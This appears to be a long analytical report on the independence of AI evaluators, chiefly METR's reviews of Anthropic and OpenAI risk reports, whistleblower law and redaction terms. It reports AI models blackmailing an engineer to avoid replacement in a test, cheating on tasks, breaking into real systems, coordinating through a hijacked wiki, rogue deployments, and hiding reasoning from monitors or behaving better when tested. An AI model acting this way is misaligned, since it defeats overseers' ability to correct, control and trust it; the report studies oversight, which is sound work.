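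The directive also addresses retaliation against outside organisations, which SB 53 does not. It counts blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation, and it protects an organisation that the whistleblower works for. A developer could therefore be breaking the law if it cancelled an evaluation contract because one of the evaluator's employees had reported the developer. The directive is less certain to stop a developer from quietly declining to offer the evaluator access to its next model.

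European law also protects a worker who goes public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. As in the federal bill, no agreement can waive her rights.

To be protected under the directive, she must report a breach of EU law and not simply a danger. Ignoring the virus study could itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. Geography is a bigger obstacle, because each member state applies the directive through its own law, and a contractor working in San Francisco for a Californian company might not be able to rely on any of those laws.

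The table compares what would protect each worker from the developer after a report to a government.

| Worker | California law | Federal bill, if passed | EU law, for work in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried evaluator | Protection for reports of catastrophic risks and violations | Protection for reports of violations and unaddressed dangers | Protection for reports of breaches |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Protection for reports of violations only | The same as for the evaluator | The same as for the evaluator |
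| Red-team contractor | None, unless a court treats him as an employee | The same, if the developer pays him | The same as for the evaluator |
| Employee of an outside organisation | None | Doubtful, since the developer doesn't pay her | Probably the same, with some protection for her organisation |

### Reports and claims so far

Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has used SB 53. The Attorney General's first annual report on disclosures by covered employees is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. A low total could mean that companies handle problems well internally or that staff are afraid to report them. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that staff may also stay silent because the Attorney General has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law.

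A dispute at OpenAI shows how narrow the law is, though it is not known to have led to a claim under it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision was unrelated to her objections. Whatever the reason, concerns about child safety would seldom meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would probably protect her only if she had reported a violation of law.

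The other dispute is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, which one of them linked to his communication with METR. METR is not among the recipients SB 53 lists, even when a covered employee is reporting a catastrophic risk. That employee would have a stronger claim if she reported the same risk to the Attorney General, who may know much less about how to test a model.

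## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's published reviews of them

Since August 2025, Anthropic has asked METR to review risk reports that Anthropic's own staff write, so an employee doesn't always need a whistleblower law to tell METR about a risk. In these reports, salaried employees argue that Anthropic's models pose little danger. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, judges much of the same evidence and publishes its opinion. Outsiders can therefore compare the judgements of people who work under very different terms.

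### Bad news that companies published themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. The model had access to emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic's staff had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. No law then required Anthropic to publish the result.

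On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The pause delays a product, so the announcement is hard to dismiss as advertising.

Anthropic's staff have reported their own mistakes too. The company's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses from the same document, including a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

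The publication of these findings shows that salaries, shares and confidentiality clauses do not reliably suppress bad results. Companies also have reasons to publish such results, since customers may discover a flaw anyway and a system card with no bad news would persuade few people.

These disclosures still can't show what companies left out. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it told anyone.

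A company may also fail to publish a finding because it hasn't noticed it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missed transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nobody appears to have hidden the fourth incident, but Anthropic found it partly because staff were preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer.

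### The first review, October 2025

Anthropic's first risk report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

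Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about written reasoning. Models such as Claude Opus 4 write out intermediate steps before answering, and Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model could learn in training to act on a misaligned goal without writing out any reasoning about it. METR also thought that Anthropic had been too quick to rule out evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

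METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had given OpenAI. One item concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model penalized for incriminating thoughts may stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. According to METR, its questions had exposed an internal miscommunication, which could explain the wrong answer without anyone having acted to protect the value of their shares.

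METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage, but METR had no obvious way to check that answer.

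An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems by then. The published review therefore understates how much METR found wrong with Anthropic's first draft.

### Agreement with reservations, March 2026

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, rating the sabotage risk as very low but not negligible. METR agreed again, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* raised two major objections. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios but had not analysed evaluation awareness in enough depth. Second, METR had seen misbehaviour that made it doubt Anthropic's tests would catch everything. METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with five for the previous model,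 though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review. METR then wrote a second review, which dropped two significant and six minor issues, and published both. It recommended that people read the first, which covers Anthropic's original report.

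### "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion"

METR's harshest review, published on 8 May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. An AI system that could do research without people might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, which it treated as an early proxy for automating research in other fields. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

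Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked a dangerous ability. The company relied instead on the survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

Three of the 16 said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

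METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out several problems with using the survey as evidence:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw none.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.
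- The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen responses are few, and METR doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they hadn't used for long.

The one-sided follow-up can bias the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 misread the question. Two meant "likely" but ticked "unlikely", and the other two did the reverse. Contacting only the people who gave alarming answers corrects the two false alarms but not the two missed warnings.

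METR also cited its own research showing that people misjudge AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The trial is a reason to distrust the survey, but because those programmers overrated AI, it doesn't suggest that the survey understated what the model could do.

Apart from the survey, METR thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because progress could accelerate dangerously without full automation. This could happen if AI carried out all the experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that the danger would appear in AI research before it appeared in biology or cybersecurity.

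Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic wrote its report, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer on evidence that couldn't establish it. Doing the same with a stronger model would be dangerous, and Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

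In its review, METR also objected that Anthropic had wrongly counted one of the five employees as answering no to the key question. That employee had never directly answered it after the follow-up, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. On that assumption, METR wrote a second review that dropped one significant and one minor issue. Its verdict stayed the same, because clearer wording in the report couldn't fix the survey itself. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people next time, word the questions neutrally and offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1%)".

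### The reviews of October and November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized their verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

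By then, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had acknowledged as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. METR had raised that point in both of its sabotage reviews.

In November METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

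The disagreement seems to be about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up the work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The company still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

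Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its private estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to the threshold, or that the company thought it might already have crossed it. METR could point this out because it had read both versions.

METR published its own study of the acceleration on the same day. Its staff had held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data at Anthropic over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

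Readers can't fully check how METR arrived at that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The benchmark analysis that METR could publish gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, so readers would need the redacted evidence to see why METR settled on about two. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about the pace of AI progress, but a company protecting its lead would also want the information removed.

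### What Anthropic could remove and what METR had to take on trust

The terms of the reviews differed. Anthropic had the most formal power over METR's text in the three reviews where it had a veto, but it made little visible use of that power.

| METR's review | Anthropic's power over the text | Effect on the published review |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Publication review under an NDA | None |
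| March 2026, sabotage | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| May 2026, automated research | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October 2026, misalignment | Redaction and veto | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026, automated research | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |

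Anthropic could have blocked the May review but let it appear, which is good evidence that the company would accept an embarrassing verdict. Refusing would have hurt Anthropic, because METR was free to mention throughout that a review was under way, and people would have noticed if none had appeared. But Anthropic has never had to decide whether to veto a review that concluded a model was too dangerous to use, and OpenAI has never had to decide whether to approve one.

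The heavy redactions came in November, when METR had seen far more confidential material. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's openness from the number of redactions unless they also know how much the reviewer saw.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in its own sabotage reports. METR considered whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the company had balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement. In the March review, METR accepted all five redactions on balance but thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little downside. It also corrected two labels. A passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and one removed for public safety also protected Anthropic's own security.

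In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to summarise redacted information about how much Anthropic had increased computing power and improved its methods between an earlier model and Opus 4. The final report stated that METR had received an estimate. METR could not directly verify it, so readers who relied on METR's review also had to rely on Anthropic for the estimate's accuracy.

Private evidence sometimes made METR's criticism milder. In March, METR withdrew several objections after Anthropic answered them in correspondence, and it labelled each one so that readers could see this. Private evidence could also count against Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less concerned about that result but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

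METR had less control over a summary it wrote for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card in September 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR then approved the final text. METR was not paid for this work either.

### Employment, method or the critic's role

Anthropic's staff and METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low or very low, so salaries and shares produced no visible gap between their overall ratings. They disagreed about how well the evidence supported those ratings and, in November, about an early warning threshold.

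METR's March and May reviews help to separate the effects of method from those of employment terms. Both times, METR was unpaid, had signed the same kind of NDA and faced the same veto. It criticised the same survey of 16 people in both reviews. In March, the survey was one of several supports for Anthropic's case, and METR found that the evidence had weak points. By May, the case rested mainly on the survey, and METR found the evidence inadequate. Since METR's terms were the same both times, they can't explain the harsher finding, but it can be explained by Anthropic's heavier reliance on the survey.

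The reviewer's role probably explains much of the remaining difference. A risk report has to reach a conclusion and defend it, while a review looks for weaknesses. Salaried staff can also be reviewers. Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the 2025 sabotage report, and the company published it alongside METR's.

Employment terms are most likely to have mattered in the survey. Five people gave their employer an unwelcome answer, and the organisers knew who they were. After private conversations with them, the published count of such answers was zero. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think they involved strong pressure. The five may have misunderstood the question. Anthropic had also published their original answers in the Opus 4.6 system card, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to hide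 them. It could have avoided the doubt by following up with all 16 people, or by having someone outside the company follow up.

The comparison would also mislead if METR were too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent, and that staff who dealt with Anthropic might have to withdraw if they followed the rules for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. If those ties softened its reviews, a reviewer without them would have disagreed with Anthropic more. The May verdict suggests that the ties didn't prevent serious criticism, though METR agreed with Anthropic on the overall risk.

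A cleaner test would give salaried critics and unpaid outsiders the same unredacted draft, and publish both groups' objections before either group had seen the other's. The 2025 reviews came close to this, but METR received a draft of the internal review while it was working on its own review.

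## METR's 2026 agreements for assessments inside AI companies

When METR reviews an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic has already chosen the evidence and made the argument. In 2026 METR also began writing its own assessments, using confidential information from several AI companies, and some of its staff worked in the companies' offices. The new agreements gave METR more control over its text. METR was unusually open about how its need for the companies' cooperation still affected what it published.

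### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their written reasoning. Each also answered a detailed questionnaire METR designed, according to Charnock and colleagues' September 2026 paper on embedded assessments.

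METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators had required approval. As a courtesy, METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

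Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note to readers. Each company could also withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.

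METR said that its reliance on good working relationships with AI companies influenced both the terms and its later decisions. This was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it led METR to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

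The missing comparisons are a loss for outsiders, because a government deciding which company to inspect first needs to know which has the weakest safeguards. METR's confidentiality policy, which METR described in February 2026, also discourages broad comparisons. Staff may say that one company's model did better than another's on a particular kind of task. Outside official communications, they should avoid blanket statements, such as that a company has nothing close to a certain capability, and any comment about a developer must rest on public information. These rules protect secrets that METR has promised to keep, but they also prevent an evaluator who has seen inside four companies from telling a journalist which one worries her most.

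### How the hope of future access affects a report

No fee was at stake, and METR has not reported any threats. But the companies took part voluntarily, and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. An evaluator who wants companies to take part again may leave things out, even if she cares only about informing the public.

Suppose she values continued access to a company at 100 points of public benefit. She has a small criticism worth one point to readers, and she thinks publishing it would make the company two percentage points more likely to refuse the next assessment. Publishing would gain one point and lose two on average, so she leaves it out. She would still publish a finding worth 30 points unless it raised the chance of a refusal by more than 30 percentage points.

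With these invented figures, the evaluator drops small criticisms first and keeps serious ones, which fits what METR described. The company needn't say anything to her for this to happen. But she has to decide for herself which criticisms are small. Twenty minor faults at one company might together show that it was careless, which could be worth far more than 20 points, yet an evaluator who weighed them one at a time would publish none of them. A finding that was certain to end the relationship would have to be worth more than 100 points for her to publish it.

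A reader of METR's online summary put the problem bluntly: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR said it stood by its claims and conclusions even after taking all this into account. That is a good defence of what it published, because omitting a weak claim doesn't make the other claims false, and a careful writer would drop an accusation she couldn't support whether or not it offended anyone. The main conclusion was also unflattering to the companies. METR found that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust, and it expected the danger to grow within months.

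The defence is weaker for the omissions, because readers can't judge claims they have never seen. METR conceded that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. METR was less cautious in its progress report to donors, where it called the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date and didn't mention the silent exit.

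### What a silent exit does to the evidence

METR prepared the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures, so a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn. If a fifth company did this, the public was not supposed to find out.

Companies with worse results have more reason to leave. Suppose 50 companies begin an assessment over several years and 20 receive adverse findings. Ten of those 20 leave. Two of the 30 with favourable results also leave, for unrelated reasons such as a staff shortage.

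| | Adverse | Favourable | Share that is adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments begun | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Assessments published | 10 | 28 | 26% |
| Assessments ended by an exit | 10 | 2 | 83% |

Readers who treat the published assessments as typical will underestimate the share of adverse results by about a third, even if the assessments are accurate.

The bottom row shows why a company would want to leave without an announcement. If METR announced each exit, readers could infer that a company that left had probably received bad news. Without announcements, readers can't tell the 12 companies that left from those that never took part. Suppose 30 companies never took part, and 12 of them would have had adverse results. Readers then see 42 companies without a published assessment, and 22 of them (52%) had adverse results or would have had them. That isn't far above the 40% readers would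 have assumed for any company. xAI, for example, does not appear in METR's report, but its absence alone doesn't show whether it declined, left or was never invited.

A company's exit can distort an industry-wide report more seriously. If four companies' internal risks score 2, 3, 3 and 8 out of ten and the company scoring 8 leaves, the average falls from 4 to 2.7 and the highest score from 8 to 3. The change in the highest score matters more because one careless company may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

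A company's right to leave can also influence a report even if no company uses it. Until a company approves its disclosures, it can withdraw all its confidential information, so METR may give way on one redaction in negotiations to keep the rest.

METR had a practical reason to offer the exit, because some of the four companies might have refused to start without it. If exits were forbidden and only companies that expected good results agreed to take part, the bias would remain. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer can block publication of the findings, but the evaluator still publishes the purpose and dates of the assessment. The two companies in the example that left for innocent reasons would then come under suspicion, but they could explain why they left.

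Even publishing only the number of companies that left would help. A reader who knew that 12 of the 50 companies had left, and that 10 of the 38 published assessments were adverse, could work out that the true share of adverse assessments was between 20% and 44%. With only five companies, however, people might easily guess which ones had left.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

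In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic examining part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues identify this as the first embedded assessment, meaning one with employee-like access, at a leading AI developer. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration separately from the Frontier Risk Report, although METR discussed some of the findings in that report.

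METR's stay at Anthropic was a single engagement, with only a tentative plan for another. METR's public account did not describe a formal procedure for taking a concern to senior management or the board if Anthropic refused to act on it. METR did publish adverse findings from the stay.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigate inside the company, along with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms they worked under.

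The original plan was for two days in late July. OpenAI invited the team back for two more visits in August, making six days in all. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded several matters on which an adverse finding could have been especially awkward:

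- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern of similar behaviour
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate

The team couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it, but they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

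OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. In response to OpenAI's comments on matters other than secrecy, METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and readers can't tell whether those changes softened it.

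METR again admitted that it had considered the consequences of its wording. It knew that the report might discourage AI companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and this affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. It worried that a harsh report might limit other investigators' access as well as its own, so even an evaluator who never expected to return to OpenAI could have felt the same pressure.

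The extra visits show that a company's discretion can also help its evaluators. A company has a reason to remove a limitation if it knows the evaluator will publish it. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 selected records. After METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back, provided a much fuller set, and let the team use its models ten times as fast.

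Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, disagreed in the comments about how independent the investigation was. One argued that it wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the text, withdraw its free computing and decline to invite METR again. This reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. A third thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

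The terms didn't stop one of the investigators from expressing alarm in a personal essay published that week. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the incident "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". This is evidence that the team wasn't simply speaking for OpenAI. But a warning about AI in general harms OpenAI less than criticism of its own conduct, so the essay doesn't show whether the team held back criticism of the company.

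### The terms recommended by Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on terms before an assessment begins. The agreement would give the evaluator editorial control and the developer a narrow right to redact, and it would require a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and would have to say publicly which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejected the others.

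Evaluators would disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Registered audit firms in the United States must do this in writing before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Charnock and colleagues don't propose excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company, because too few people have the necessary expertise. Disclosure lets readers discount a mild verdict from someone whose former colleagues run the team under review, though they still won't know by how much.

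A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from immediately taking a job at the company they had assessed or at one of its competitors. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company next year has a reason to assess it gently, and one who moves to a competitor may take the company's secrets along. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. But such a rule would make evaluation a less attractive career, because AI companies offer many of the jobs evaluators are qualified for.

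The contract would also preserve any whistleblowing rights that evaluators have, exempt protected reports from confidentiality, and forbid retaliation. These protections would apply against the evaluator's own organisation as well as the developer. An organisation that fears losing access might silence its own staff. California's SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from the developer, so a contractual promise would be the main safeguard for many of them.

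Serious findings would go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person didn't deal with them adequately, the evaluator could go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An agreed route to the board would have made Nathan Labenz's conversation with an OpenAI board member a normal part of red-teaming. That route would achieve less if the directors lacked the independence or the will to overrule management. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a route to government for the most serious unresolved cases, but they expect this to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary.

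Court cases are harder to plan for. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that fears a similar order may be reluctant to give evaluators documents or let them keep detailed notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators tell the company about any legal demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. These steps would make publicity less likely, but a written finding could still be used as evidence against the company.

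### How far the companies have kept their promises

In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators at Anthropic. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. According to Charnock and colleagues, he offered the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He also proposed letting companies redact certain kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

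Within weeks, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard for evaluators who use Anthropic's equipment in its offices.

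Six METR employees moved into Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026, in French) emphasised that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, and Anthropic's power to require redactions turned out to matter a great deal in practice.

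METR's November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research was an early test. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect, which makes a right to disclose redactions less useful in those cases.

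The November terms also differed from Amodei's proposal by letting Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just information in certain sensitive categories. Anthropic's worry about helping other developers would probably have qualified as commercial sensitivity under the narrower rule. But the November terms as written also let Anthropic remove an embarrassing fact just because it wasn't yet public. The main safeguard against this was METR's right to tell readers that something important was missing.

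| Assessment | What the company could remove | What METR told readers, or could tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Its own non-public information | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether important redactions remained that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe |
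| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether redactions were material to the conclusions |

OpenAI has not gone as far as Anthropic. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had reported weaknesses. This was longer than the August investigation, but it was not a permanent team. Altman's promise, as Charnock and colleagues report it, covered the level of access but not its duration, so OpenAI may not consider a permanent team part of its commitment. METR's list of publications up to early November shows no continuing assessment at OpenAI like the one at Anthropic.

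### Whether evaluators come to identify with their hosts

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, but they acknowledge that long-term proximity could weaken evaluators' independence. An evaluator who works beside the same engineers for a year learns how hard they try and why they made each compromise. She may come to see a known weakness as an understandable delay, when a newcomer would call it a failure. Rules about equity or payment can't prevent this, because it can happen without any change to her shares or contract.

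Long stays also uncover more problems. Staff may tell an evaluator they see every day about worries they haven't raised with management, and a resident evaluator can check whether the company fixed last month's problem. Suppose a visitor finds four problems and reports them all, while a resident finds nine and plays down two. The public still learns more from the resident, unless those two are the most serious.

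Staff confide more when they feel safe. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators can't see them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which could make others more careful about talking to METR, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. American bank regulators permanently station supervisors at the largest banks, and nuclear regulators station at least two inspectors at each power plant. They can also become friendly with their hosts, but the law gives them access and their hosts can't send them away. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is true because the arrangement is voluntary, but Anthropic has announced METR's presence so publicly that its departure would almost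 certainly be noticed. A less visible risk is that Anthropic keeps the team but answers its questions more slowly.

Evaluators can rotate regularly, as nuclear inspectors do, but each replacement needs time to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified. Charnock and colleagues therefore also suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review the findings. METR has such staff, but they would need to see the confidential evidence to review the findings properly, and METR's policy restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved.

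## Evaluators who take AI companies' money and evaluators who refuse it

Evaluation organisations disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test, and even those that refuse cash use large amounts of free computing. Donors pay the METR team that works inside Anthropic. Anthropic itself pays for the embedded team from Accenture, although it would prefer a pooled fund or a government to pay.

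### The case for charging

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, generally asks its clients for a fair market price, at least until a better way of funding evaluation exists. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it explains that it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like older, established ones and thinks evaluators deserve fair pay.

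Apollo won't accept work if the payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from any organisation it tests or expects to test. Employees with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.

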